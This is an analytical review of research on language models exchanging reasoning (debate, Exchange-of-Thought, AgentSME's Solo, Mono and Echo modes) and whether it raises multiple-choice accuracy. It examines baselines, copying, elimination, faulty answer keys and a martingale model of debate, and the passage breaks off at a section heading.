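# Exchange of Reasoning Between Language Models and Multiple-Choice Accuracy

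## The three ways of answering and how they are compared

In an exchange of reasoning between language models, two or more models first answer a question separately, then read what the others wrote and answer again. Researchers usually call this debate, although the models need not take opposite sides. Much of the testing uses exam-style multiple-choice questions, because a program can mark them without judging the wording. The issue is whether the exchange produces more correct answers than the same models would give alone and, if so, whether reading another model's reasoning caused the improvement.

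### Agents, tokens and sampled answers

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The software then picks one, appends it and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Unless the software always picks the most likely token, the choice is partly random, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. An answer produced this way is called a sampled answer, and it is one of many the model could have given.

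The randomness is hard to remove. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with OpenAI's GPT-4o at temperature zero, the least random setting. They asked the model 198 graduate-level science questions three times each, in identical words. When they compared the answers to each question in pairs, the two answers differed in 22.4% of the pairs.

In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are ordinary text, so they use tokens, and an experimenter can copy them from one model's reply into another model's prompt. In most of these experiments, "exchanging reasoning" means only this copying.

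In this literature, an agent is a language model with its own prompt and conversation. Some agents also have tools such as a web browser, but Tillmann (2025) notes in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* that agents in problem-solving systems generally interact only through text. Two agents can be copies of the same model. When researchers write that such copies answer independently, they mean only that neither copy receives the other's output. The copies may well make the same mistake because they share the same training.

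Guessing blindly on questions with four options, one of them right, gives an expected accuracy of 25%. Over 100 questions, a guesser gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of a little over four, so scores of 21 and 29 are both common. A model can score below 25% if it consistently picks attractive wrong options, and a test made up of questions that models usually miss will contain many of them. Partial knowledge raises accuracy. A model that can rule out one wrong option and guesses among the rest is right a third of the time, and one that can rule out two is right half the time.

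### One question, three arrangements

Suppose an invented question says that a clock takes five seconds to strike six, measured from the first stroke to the last, and asks how long it takes to strike twelve, measured the same way. The options are (A) 10 seconds, (B) 11 seconds, (C) 12 seconds and (D) 13 seconds. The right answer is B, because six strokes have five one-second pauses between them and twelve strokes have eleven. Two models, X and Y, are available to answer the question.

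In solo answering, X gets only the question and the four options. It writes that twelve is twice six, so striking twelve takes twice as long as striking six, and answers A. This is X's final answer, and it is wrong.

In one-way consultation, Y gets the question first, counts the pauses, and answers B. The experimenter pastes Y's reasoning into X's prompt below the question. X reads both and answers, perhaps with B this time. Y is the sender and X is the receiver, and Y's answer doesn't change.

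In two-way exchange, X and Y first answer alone, X with A and Y with B. The experimenter then gives each model the other's reasoning, and both answer again. If X accepts the argument about pauses and Y sticks with it, both end up right. But Y has now also seen the doubling argument and may accept it. If X switches to B and Y switches to A, the pair still has one right answer out of two. Systems with three or more agents often run several rounds and finish with a vote.

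Tillmann's review describes such set-ups as directed graphs, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that can see its output. Solo answering has no arrows, one-way consultation has one, and two-way exchange between two models has one in each direction. *AgentSME for Simulating Diverse Communication Modes in Smart Education* (Yang and Zhao, 2025) compares all three directly under the names Solo, Mono and Echo.

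### What the receiver actually reads

In the first round of an exchange, Y writes its reasoning before receiving anything from X, just as a mentor does in one-way consultation. X therefore receives the same kind of text in both arrangements, and sending its own reasoning to Y at the same time cannot help X in that round.

| Arrangement | What model X reads before its final answer |
|---|---|
| Solo answering | The question |
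| One-way consultation | The question and Y's first reasoning |
| Two-way exchange, one round, X's first attempt dropped | The question and Y's first reasoning |
| Two-way exchange, one round, X's first attempt kept | The question, Y's first reasoning and X's own first reasoning |
| Two-way exchange, two rounds, all attempts kept | All of the above, X's second reasoning, and Y's second reasoning, which Y wrote after reading X |

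The second and third rows are identical, so for the receiver, two-way exchange differs from one-way consultation only if X keeps its own first attempt or if there are further rounds. Keeping the first attempt lets X compare the two arguments and look for the step where they differ. A further round lets Y reply to X's actual mistake, for instance by pointing out that doubling the strokes does not double the pauses. A mentor writing in advance could not have known to mention that. If a one-way design also lets the receiver answer first and keep that answer, even the fourth row no longer distinguishes the two arrangements.

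A large gap between one-way and two-way results after a single round is therefore a reason to check the prompts. Yang and Zhao's algorithm listings, for example, use the same update step in both modes. The scoring also matters because both models revise their answers in two-way exchange, but only one does in one-way consultation.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Accuracy*, built an experiment around this problem. Three agents answer each question alone, and the researchers freeze these first attempts and reuse them in every condition. They then test each sender and receiver pair separately in both directions, which gives six directions for three agents. Every test starts from the frozen attempts, so no revised answer affects another test. The receiver always keeps the question, its own reasoning and its own answer. In one condition, it can revise its answer but gets no message.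 Everything else stays the same, so any difference from that condition is due to the message.

### What else could produce a gain

If the models score higher after an exchange than a model does alone, at least six factors could explain the improvement, and several can contribute at once.

- The receiver may have found its error by reading the sender's argument and corrected it, which is the effect that advocates of exchange have in mind.
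- A weak model may have copied the option of a stronger partner, in which case the stronger partner alone would have done as well.
- The receiver may have needed only a second attempt, for in Hao and colleagues' main experiment, on questions that had split five copies of GPT-4o, 37% of answers changed when the model reconsidered without seeing any peer.
- Several answers to one question allow a vote, and the most common answer is often right where a single draw is wrong, whether or not the models communicate.
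- The sender's text may have ruled out the receiver's wrong option without revealing the right one, after which a guess among the remaining three succeeds a third of the time.
- The models may have profited from extra computing, since on one set of arithmetic problems *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports 22,346 tokens per question for debate, 12,461 for self-correction and 1,811 for a single agent.

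Each of these needs its own comparison. A score for the stronger model alone tests for copying. A second attempt without a peer tests for the effect of being asked again, and a vote over independent answers tests for pooling. The early papers on exchange included only some of these comparisons.

### Debate and Exchange-of-Thought

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, May 2023) set out the procedure that most later work follows. Several copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' full responses and is asked to use them as additional advice and give an updated response. This step can be repeated. If the copies still disagree after the last round, the majority answer is used. Each copy's own earlier solution stays in its conversation, so this is the kind of two-way exchange that differs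 from consultation.

In the main experiments, three copies of ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, debated for two rounds. Debate was compared with three baselines: a single answer, a single agent that criticises and revises its own answer (called reflection), and a majority vote. On 100 questions from MMLU, a broad collection of four-option exam questions, a single answer scored 63.9%, reflection 57.7% and debate 71.1%. The preprint included no vote on this test, but the 2024 conference version added one, which scored 67.0%. Debate led a single answer by about seven points and the vote by about four. Each score has an error margin of nearly five points, so the ranges for debate and the vote overlap. The vote also pooled only three answers, while three agents debating for two rounds write at least six.

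The fall in accuracy under reflection suggests that a second look does not help by itself on this kind of question, and so that the peers' contribution matters in debate. But reflection is a rough control at best, because its prompt asks the model to criticise its own work and the debate prompt does not.

On school-level maths word problems, Du and colleagues report accuracies of 77% for a single agent, 81% for the vote and 85% for debate. In a small trial on 20 such problems, ChatGPT alone solved 14 and Google's Bard alone solved 11, while the two solved 17 after debating each other. Du and colleagues also print transcripts in which every agent starts out wrong and the group reaches the right answer, and they conclude that debate does more than amplify an answer some agent already had. Li and colleagues later found such recoveries to be rare. Du and colleagues list two limitations, the computation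 debate requires and models' difficulty processing long debates.

Yin, Sun and colleagues followed in December 2023 with *Exchange-of-Thought*, in which they asked which models should read which others' reasoning. They started from a weakness of majority voting, which discards a correct answer when only a minority of attempts reach it. Of the questions that models got wrong on AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test, 54 had the right answer somewhere among the sampled attempts and 23 did not. A model that reads the reasoning behind a correct minority answer might be persuaded by it.

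The four communication patterns differ in which models receive each other's reasoning. In Memory, every model receives every other model's reasoning. In Report, one central model receives reasoning from all the others, and the others receive it only from the central one. In Relay, the models form a ring, and each receives reasoning from the one before it. Debate has a narrower meaning here than usual. The models form a tree in which two child models receive each other's reasoning, and a parent model receives reasoning from both but sends nothing back. If a model's own previous answer counts as a message, *n* models receive *n*² messages per round in Memory, 3*n* − 2 in Report, 2*n* in Relay and 7(*n* − 1)/2 in Debate. For three models, the totals are nine, seven, six and seven, respectively.

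The prompt contains a "friend's" solution and an instruction for the receiving model to re-examine its previous answer. From the second round, it also includes a confidence figure for the friend, which is the share of the friend's answers so far that match its most frequent answer. The exchange stops when all three models agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, the majority answer is used.

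Yin and colleagues tested exchange among three GPT-3.5 models against a single chain of thought, votes over three, five and ten sampled chains, and progressive hints, a method in which one model answers again with its own earlier answers as hints. On AQuA, the single chain scored 55.1%, the votes scored 62.1%, 64.0% and 66.4%, and the four exchange patterns scored between 69.4% and 70.9%. Progressive hints, the closest of these methods to a second attempt, scored 60.6%, a figure Yin and colleagues took from an earlier paper.

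That is a stronger result than Du and colleagues' on multiple-choice questions, because the exchange beat a fairly large vote. Across all six mathematics tests, the Relay pattern leads the ten-chain vote by 0.9 points on average, but about four-fifths of that lead comes from AQuA, the only multiple-choice test of the six. On each of the others, the two methods are within a point of each other. It is unclear why having options to choose from should favour exchange. AQuA has only 254 questions, and the exchange scores varied by one to three points from run to run, but the AQuA result is probably not a fluke, because all four patterns also beat the ten-chain vote on CommonsenseQA, another multiple-choice test. It is harder to tell what produced the result, since the exchange models had assigned characters and confidence figures as well as each other's reasoning, and could take from three to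 fifteen responses per question.

Later controls changed how researchers read gains like these. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, reran Du and colleagues' procedure on a full set of maths problems and found that a vote over the same number of responses did better. Experiments after that added a second attempt without input from peers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, reviews this work and observes that what an improvement can establish depends on the baseline. A lead over one solo answer is evidence for the combination of repeated attempts, pooled answers and added text. To credit the exchange itself, researchers have to give the other methods the same opportunities and still find a difference.

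## The study that compares solo, one-way and two-way answering directly

In August 2025, Yang and Zhao compared solo, one-way and two-way answering using the same models and questions. Their system, AgentSME, simulates three ways of learning: a student working alone (Solo), a student consulting a mentor (Mono) and two peers comparing their reasoning (Echo). Neither Du and colleagues nor Yin and colleagues tested a one-way arrangement, in which one model revises its answer and its partner does not. Yang and Zhao report far larger gains from exchange than the early debate papers did, and their published procedure does not fully explain them.

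### Models, questions and procedure

Yang and Zhao test six models, two each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They classify GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner and Qwen-Plus as high-capacity, and GPT-3.5-Turbo, DeepSeek-Chat and Qwen-Turbo-Latest as base-capacity. Each model writes out its reasoning and then picks one of four options. The software clears the model's context before the next question.

The questions come from *CMMLU* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a Chinese counterpart to MMLU with 11,528 four-option questions on 67 subjects, from primary school to professional level. Yang and Zhao used the sociology section, in which they count 264 questions. Li, Zhang and colleagues list 226, and Yang and Zhao do not explain the difference.

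Before the main test, each model answered every question five times alone, at a temperature of 0.7, giving 30 answers per question across all models. Yang and Zhao then sorted the questions by the share of wrong answers. The high-difficulty set had 20 questions with more than 80% wrong answers, the medium set had 21 with 50% to 80%, and the low set had 44 with 20% to 50%. They left out the other 179 questions, which had less than 20% wrong answers.

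Leaving out the easy questions hides a possible harm of exchange. A model can abandon a right answer after reading a bad argument, and models start with the most right answers on easy questions. The omission also makes the gain look bigger than it would be on the whole subject. Across the 85 remaining questions, mean accuracy rises from 43% alone to 73% after exchange, or about 25 more right answers. If exchange left accuracy on the other 179 questions unchanged, the gain over all 264 would be just under ten percentage points. Exchange would have to lower accuracy on the omitted questions by about 14 points to cancel that gain.

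The difficulty levels reflect how hard the questions are for the six models as a group, but GPT-3.5-Turbo answering alone gets only 22% of the low-difficulty questions right. Using a different group of models would also change which questions fall into each level.

In the main test, Yang and Zhao ran each arrangement for ten rounds. In Mono, the software adds the mentor's reasoning to the learner's prompt without further instructions. In Echo, the two partners are always different models. Yang and Zhao describe the pairing as random, but their pseudo-code runs through every pair of models, and their numbers fit the pseudo-code better. If a model answered each of the 20 questions once per round, it would give 200 answers, and its mean accuracy would be a multiple of 0.005. On the high-difficulty questions, this holds for all the solo means but none of the Echo means, so each model must have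 answered each question several times per round in Echo, presumably with different partners.

### Accuracy by model and difficulty

The table gives each model's mean accuracy as Yang and Zhao report it, with the average of the six models in the last row.

| Model | High: solo | High: one-way | High: two-way | Medium: solo | Medium: one-way | Medium: two-way | Low: solo | Low: one-way | Low: two-way |
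|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 0.120 | 0.055 | 0.587 | 0.395 | 0.443 | 0.849 | 0.857 | 0.863 | 0.958 |
| GPT-4o | 0.035 | 0.059 | 0.367 | 0.185 | 0.262 | 0.627 | 0.630 | 0.679 | 0.877 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.120 | 0.162 | 0.502 | 0.684 | 0.618 | 0.799 | 0.786 | 0.860 | 0.935 |
| Qwen-Turbo-Latest | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.521 | 0.107 | 0.092 | 0.747 | 0.504 | 0.509 | 0.896 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.284 | 0.205 | 0.156 | 0.475 | 0.218 | 0.321 | 0.570 |
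| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.394 | 0.580 | 0.586 | 0.806 | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.937 |
| Six-model mean | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.443 | 0.359 | 0.360 | 0.717 | 0.627 | 0.670 | 0.862 |

Every model does best in two-way exchange at every level. One-way consultation does almost the same as solo answering on questions at the high and medium levels, and about four points better on those at the low level.

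The text of the paper does not always match this table. Yang and Zhao report gains of 0.249 to 0.467 from two-way exchange on high-difficulty questions. They seem to have subtracted the lowest solo score (GPT-4o's) from the lowest two-way score (GPT-3.5-Turbo's), and the highest solo score from the highest two-way score. Measured against each model's own solo score, the gains run from 0.199 for GPT-3.5-Turbo to 0.471 for Qwen-Turbo-Latest. Yang and Zhao also report gains of 0.001 or less from one-way consultation on these questions, but the changes in the table run from a loss of 0.065 for Qwen-Plus to a gain of 0.042 for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

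Yang and Zhao's conclusion that the advantage of exchange grows with difficulty is only loosely true. The mean gain over solo answering is 0.235 on low-difficulty questions, 0.358 on medium and 0.368 on high, so nearly all of the growth comes between low and medium. Only Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-Chat gain more at each step up in difficulty, and GPT-3.5-Turbo gains less. Easy questions also leave less room for improvement, and the share of solo errors that exchange removes falls with difficulty, from 63% on low to 56% on medium and 40% on high.

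### What the p-values establish

Yang and Zhao report a p-value of 0.002 for each of the 36 comparisons of Echo with Solo or Mono. They do not name the test, but 0.002 is the smallest p-value that an exact two-sided signed-rank test on ten rounds can give. If two arrangements were equally good, each round's difference would be equally likely to favour either one, so all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns of plus and minus signs would be equally likely. All ten differences have the same sign in only two of these patterns, and 2/1,024 is about 0.002. If this was the test, Echo won all ten rounds in every comparison, though the p-values would be the same if it had won each round by a single question.

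Every round reuses the same questions, so further rounds would measure more precisely how the six models behave on those 20 high-difficulty questions but would not show that the result holds for new ones. For that purpose, the sample size is 20 regardless of the number of rounds. In the worst case, where each question is either always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly after exchange, the standard error of a mean of 0.443 is 0.11, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.66. The lower end is still well above the one-way mean of 0.081, so a lucky draw of questions is a poor explanation for the whole gain. The size of the gain is still quite uncertain, even for sociology.

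Selecting questions by their error rate can shift later scores towards the average, because extreme scores tend to be less extreme when a test is repeated. Yang and Zhao ran Solo again in the main test, so the solo figures already include any such shift.

The spread of the two-way scores is harder to explain. If the answers to 20 questions vary independently, the standard deviation of the score can be at most 0.112. On the high-difficulty questions, five of the six models exceed this limit in Echo, and Qwen-Turbo-Latest reaches 0.187. Yang and Zhao describe this as variability between rounds. Differences between partners are a more likely cause, since a model may do well with one and badly with another, but Yang and Zhao publish no scores by pair.

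### How much copying could contribute

The gain on the high-difficulty questions is far larger than wrong models could get by copying right partners. A model alone is right 7.5% of the time on average, so at most 15% of pairs contain a right answer, and reaching 15% would require that partners are never right on the same question. Even if the wrong model in each such pair always copied its partner and the right one never changed its answer, mean accuracy would be only about 15%.

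To reach 0.443, models must also become right after exchanges in which both started out wrong. The rate at which a receiver does this is called both-wrong recovery. With perfect copying in 15% of pairs, the rate *r* in the other 85% has to satisfy 0.15 + 0.85*r* = 0.443, which gives

*r* = (0.443 − 0.15)/(1 − 0.15) ≈ 0.34.

So a model has to reach the right answer in at least about 34% of the cases where it and its partner both start out wrong. Less favourable assumptions raise this required rate. If partners' right answers overlap as much as their solo scores allow, only about 10% of pairs contain a right answer, and the required rate is 38%. If partners are never both right on the same question, but each pair that starts with one right answer also ends with just one, the required rate is 43%.

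The minimum both-wrong recovery also varies widely between models. Adding each model's solo score to the average of its partners' solo scores gives the highest score it could reach by copying. On that basis, the minimum is 15% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 28% for GPT-4o, 31% for DeepSeek-Chat, 39% for DeepSeek-Reasoner, 45% for Qwen-Turbo-Latest and 49% for Qwen-Plus.

Yang and Zhao do not report accuracy in the first round of the exchange, so these calculations use solo accuracy instead. The two should be close because the models and questions are the same. But if the first prompt in Echo differed from the one in Solo, some of the gain could have arisen before any model read another's reasoning.

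Copying could explain more of the results at the other difficulty levels. The same calculation for every pair gives copying an upper limit of about 0.70 on medium questions, just below the observed 0.717, and 0.97 on low-difficulty questions, well above the observed 0.862. Only the high-difficulty results require many cases in which both models start with a wrong answer and then reach the right one, which Li and colleagues found to be rare.

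Pooling answers cannot account for the gain on those questions either. In the sorting rounds, at most five of the 30 answers to each question were right. The other 25 or more were split among three wrong options, so at least one of these had nine or more. Choosing the most common answer would therefore have been wrong on all 20 questions. A second attempt is harder to rule out as the cause, because no model in AgentSME reconsiders its answer without reading a peer's response. Hao and colleagues find that many answers change when models reconsider alone.

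### Elimination as a possible mechanism

Exchanging arguments can help even when both models are wrong, especially if they chose different answers. Suppose the right answer to a four-option question is B, model X has chosen A and model Y has chosen C. After the exchange, each model has an argument for A and an argument for C. If it finds the flaw in both, it can guess between B and D and be right half the time. If both models chose A and then reject it, three options remain and a guess is right a third of the time.

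A model could reach the reported scores without finding the right argument, at least if it eliminated wrong options nearly perfectly. A both-wrong recovery rate of 34% is barely more than it would get by discarding one wrong option each time and guessing evenly among the rest. Qwen-Plus would need a rate of 49%, which is almost exactly what it would get by discarding two different wrong options each time.

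There are reasons to doubt that it did. A model is unlikely to discard an answer that its partner also gives, and models often share their mistakes. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 3,076 medical questions to twelve models from six providers. All twelve missed 107 of the questions, and on 94 of these at least eight models chose the same wrong option, which means that at least 42% of the possible pairs of models shared an answer. In AgentSME, if only pairs that disagree can eliminate anything, and they then guess right half the time, about 69% of the pairs in which both models were wrong on the high-difficulty questions would have to disagree. Disagreement could well be that common for sociology questions and these six models, but the study gives no figures on it.

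Elimination also requires a model to reject both its own argument and its partner's, when it could instead adopt its partner's answer. If X moves from A to C and Y moves from C to A, both are still wrong. Elimination fits the size of the gain, but without transcripts it remains a hypothesis.

### Why the solo scores are below chance

On the high-difficulty questions the solo mean is 7.5%, far below the 25% expected from blind guessing. The way the questions were selected does not explain this. If all six models had guessed blindly on a question, it would have had about a one in five chance of getting five or fewer right answers out of 30 and landing in the high-difficulty set, but accuracy on such questions would have returned to about 25% in the main test. Qwen-Turbo-Latest got exactly one of the 20 questions right in each of its ten solo rounds, which would almost never happen with blind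 guessing. The models must have consistently favored wrong options, or options that the answer key marks as wrong.

An incorrect answer key would have this effect, since models that know the subject would keep choosing the right option and being marked wrong. Selecting questions that models miss therefore collects those with incorrect keys. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the keys of their hardest medical questions. It judged the key wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve models had missed, and for 60 of 445 questions on which their four leading models disagreed. No clinician confirmed these judgements, and Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that models trained on overlapping text can share a mistake. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 faulted 61% of the keys in the first group and 13% in the second.

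*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives similar evidence. It uses a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers at the same time. An indicator based on this method flagged suspicious questions in seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

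No one seems to have audited CMMLU independently. Li, Zhang and colleagues hired four annotators to collect the questions, mostly by running text recognition on scanned or digital PDF files. The team checked a random 5% of each subject against online sources and estimated that about 2% of the questions had a wrong key or lacked the right answer. At that rate, about five of Yang and Zhao's 264 questions would be faulty, and most of those could easily be among the 20 hardest. The rate for sociology could be quite different, because the check covered only about a dozen questions in that subject. In the English MMLU, about 6.5% of questions contain errors overall, but *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it examined.

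The usual check for wrong answer keys takes little work. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, the researchers went back to the original exam materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys among 73 questions. The other questions with scores near zero were hard, depended on an image or referred to another question that the model could not see. Yang and Zhao report no such check.

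Most of the 20 high-difficulty questions probably have the right key, and the models probably had real and stable misconceptions about them when answering alone. Faulty keys could explain the low solo scores, but they would make the two-way scores harder to explain. Four of the six models had a best two-way score of 0.800 on these questions, which means that they chose the keyed answer on 16 out of 20. Two models that reason soundly should reach the true answer, which loses them the point if the key is wrong. They would therefore be unlikely to score this high if many of the keys were wrong, unless information about the key had somehow reached them.

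### The unexplained gap between Mono and Echo

The gap between one-way and two-way results is as large as the gap between solo and two-way. Yang and Zhao attribute the first gap to dialogue, in which models clarify misunderstandings and build knowledge together, and they call Echo multi-turn. In the pseudo-code, however, the models exchange reasoning once and then give their final answers, so neither can ask a question or respond to an objection.

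The update step is also the same in both modes, except that in the pseudo-code for Echo, the first model in each pair updates its reasoning before the second model reads it. This difference cannot explain the gap between the modes. The first model is in the same position as a learner in Mono, so suppose it scores the one-way mean of 0.081 on the high-difficulty questions. For the pair to average 0.443, the second model would have to score about 0.80 after reading the revised reasoning of a partner that is right 8% of the time.

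Extra computing doesn't explain it either. Mono uses two model calls to produce one scored answer, and Echo uses four calls to produce two.

Echo may keep a model's own first attempt in its prompt while Mono does not, though Yang and Zhao do not say. That could make it easier for the model to eliminate both answers. But another experiment suggests that seeing its own earlier reasoning makes a model less likely to change its answer. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a false argument led a model to give up about 40% of its right answers on borderline questions when its earlier reasoning was out of view, and about 21% when that reasoning stayed in the conversation as its own turn. The model also corrected fewer of its errors when the wrong solution appeared as its own than when the same text appeared as another participant's. This tendency would work against a large gain in Echo.

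The weak results of Mono may explain part of the puzzle. On the low-difficulty questions, GPT-3.5-Turbo alone is right 22% of the time, and the other five models average 71%. After reading a mentor's complete reasoning, GPT-3.5-Turbo is right only 32% of the time, although copying each mentor's answer would have taken it to about 71%. After a single exchange in Echo, it reaches 57%. If the mentor's text reached the learner as described, the learner made little use of it, and it is hard to see why the same model would make so much more use of a peer's.

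An undocumented difference in the prompts could produce such a pattern. A mentor's reasoning pasted below a question without comment may look like part of the question, while a prompt to reconsider in light of a peer's solution makes the purpose of the added text clear. A difference in scoring could also produce the pattern. The Echo log stores both models' answers in one record, and the paper does not explain how each model's score is calculated from it. If a model got credit whenever either member of its pair was right, two models guessing independently among four options would score 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, very close to the two-way mean on the high-difficulty questions. Nothing in the paper indicates that Yang and Zhao scored the answers this way, and the match may be a coincidence. The prompts and the scoring code would show whether either difference exists.

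### Word diversity

Yang and Zhao also measured how varied the models' vocabulary was. Their three measures use the number of words in a text (*N*), the number of different words (*V*) and how often each word occurs.

- The inverse Simpson index is *N*(*N* − 1) divided by the sum of *f*(*f* − 1) over all different words, where *f* is a word's number of occurrences. A long text that uses all its words equally often scores roughly *V*, and a text dominated by a few words scores much less.
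- Honoré's statistic is 100 log *N*/(1 − *V*₁/*V*), where *V*₁ is the number of words that occur exactly once, so rare words raise it.
- Information entropy is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a word's share of the text, and it is highest when all the words are equally frequent.

DeepSeek-Reasoner scores near the bottom on these measures of language diversity in Solo and at the top in Echo, which Yang and Zhao interpret as exchange activating its potential for diverse language. But they standardised the six models' scores separately within each mode. A standardised score only shows how a model compares with the other five in that mode, so it can rise just because the others' vocabulary becomes less varied. These scores therefore can't show whether exchange made any model's language more diverse.

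Even a real increase would not identify a mechanism, because a model may pick up its partner's vocabulary whether it copies the partner's argument or rejects it point by point. Varied wording also doesn't go together with right answers here, since DeepSeek-Reasoner shares the highest solo accuracy on the high-difficulty questions with Qwen-Plus, whose vocabulary in Solo is among the most varied. The revised reasoning would be far more useful, because a reader could see whether a model had ruled out two options and guessed or had found the argument for the right one. The pseudo-code includes a step that logs this text, but Yang and Zhao publish none of it.

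## Theory: when exchange can raise accuracy

### The four starting states

When a receiver reads a sender's reasoning, both may have started out right, both may have started out wrong, or only the sender or only the receiver may have been right. Li and colleagues use these four states to split the receiver's accuracy after revision into four terms:

revised accuracy = *w*₀₁ × correction rate + *w*₁₀ × preservation rate + *w*₀₀ × both-wrong recovery + *w*₁₁ × both-right preservation.

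Each *w* is the share of cases that start in that state. The first digit stands for the receiver and the second for the sender, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The correction rate is how often a wrong receiver becomes right when the sender was right. The preservation rate is how often a right receiver stays right when the sender was wrong. Both-right preservation is how often the receiver stays right when both started right. The identity holds for any exchange, as long as all shares and rates come from the same cases.

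If each model in a pair is both sender and receiver, every pair with one right answer yields one case of each mixed state. The two mixed states then have the same share, *w*. If all receivers kept their first answers, these states would contribute *w* to accuracy. After revision they contribute *w* × (correction rate + preservation rate), so the change is

*w* × (correction rate + preservation rate − 1).

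In a hypothetical example, the correction rate is 0.8, the preservation rate is 0.4 and *w* is 0.1. In 100 of 1,000 cases, a receiver with a wrong answer reads a sender with the right one, and 80 of these receivers switch to the right answer. In another 100 cases, a receiver with the right answer reads a sender with a wrong one, and 60 of these receivers switch to a wrong answer. The net gain is 20 right answers, or two percentage points.

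To gain accuracy, a receiver has to switch to the sender's answer more often when the sender is right than when the sender is wrong. This means its correction rate and preservation rate must add up to more than 1. A receiver that always copies has a correction rate of 1 and a preservation rate of 0, and one that never changes its answer has the reverse, so neither gains anything. A correction rate of 0.8 also produces no gain if the preservation rate is 0.2.

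Changes on questions that both models initially get right or both get wrong can easily outweigh this gain. Suppose both are wrong on 30% of questions and both are right on 50%. Correcting 5% of the first group raises accuracy by 1.5 points, while losing 4% of the second lowers it by 2 points.

In one-way consultation, the two mixed states, where only the mentor or only the learner is right, can make up very different shares of the questions. If only the mentor is right on 30% of questions and only the learner is right on 10%, a learner that always copies the mentor gains 20 percentage points. But using the mentor's answers directly would give the same accuracy.

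### Why accuracy can stay flat over many rounds

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, built a mathematical model of debate in which expected accuracy never changes. Each agent in effect has an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each answer option. The agent's belief in an option is that colour's share of the balls, which is also the chance that the agent gives that answer. (Formally, the ball counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, from which the agent draws a set of probabilities before it draws an answer.) After each round, the agent reads the answers, including its own, and adds one ball of the matching colour for each. This is Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, with each answer counted as one observation.

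Suppose five copies of one model each start with an urn holding two balls for the right answer and three for wrong ones, so that each has a belief of 0.4 in the right answer. Each copy gives an answer, and every copy then adds one ball to its urn for each of the five answers. On average, two of the five answers will be right, so four of the ten balls in each urn will be for the right answer, and the expected belief stays at 0.4. The belief can still change in a particular case, rising to 0.6 if four answers are right or falling to 0.2 if none are.

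A sequence like this is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, equals its current value. A gambler's money behaves this way when every bet is fair. Choi and colleagues prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale if it always equals the average belief of the agents it reads, itself included. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, and so does an agent that only rereads its own answers. In this model, a single debate can drift far towards the right answer or away from it, but the expected accuracy after ten rounds is the same as that of the first answers. A second attempt by a lone agent doesn't change expected accuracy either.

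The equal-belief condition fails when the agents differ. It can fail even for identical agents if each reads only some of the others, as in a ring. But its failure alone doesn't help the group. Suppose two agents have ten balls each and beliefs of 0.2 and 0.6 in the right answer. After one exchange, their expected beliefs are about 0.23 and 0.57, so the weaker agent gains exactly as much as the stronger one loses. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that the average expected belief doesn't change when all agents read each other and have equally many balls.

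The group can gain only if a different assumption fails, namely that right and wrong answers move their readers equally. The urn model counts answers but leaves out the reasoning behind them. If a sound argument is more convincing than a flawed one, or if agents with right answers are harder to sway, belief drifts towards the truth. This is the same requirement as in the accuracy identity, where the correction rate has to exceed the rate at which right receivers become wrong.

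Later papers build in such an imbalance. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), Zhu and colleagues have agents take confidence scores into account. Expected belief in the right answer then rises if right answers tend to come with higher scores. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds the agent's private critique of the discussion to the update. Belief in the right answer rises if the critique gives that answer a larger share of its weight than the agent's current belief does. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the martingale result with a model by Hu and colleagues, in which peers' answers are evidence about a hidden concept behind the question. In that model, debate can beat a majority vote because an initial right answer can spread. All these results show that debate works if agents can tell good answers from bad ones to some degree.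 Experiments are needed to show whether they can.

Choi and colleagues also measured the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds. It stayed mostly flat, though it fell by nine points on formal logic for one of their two models. A flat average is only weak evidence for the urn model, because the average could also stay flat if agents weighed arguments carefully on some questions and were talked out of right answers on others.

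The urn model cannot produce Yang and Zhao's result on their hardest questions. When two agents both answer wrongly, each adds two balls for wrong answers, and belief in the right answer falls. Agents cannot eliminate wrong answers, because no argument removes a ball. Under this model, average accuracy would have stayed close to 7.5%, but Yang and Zhao report 44.3%.

### Voting and correlated errors

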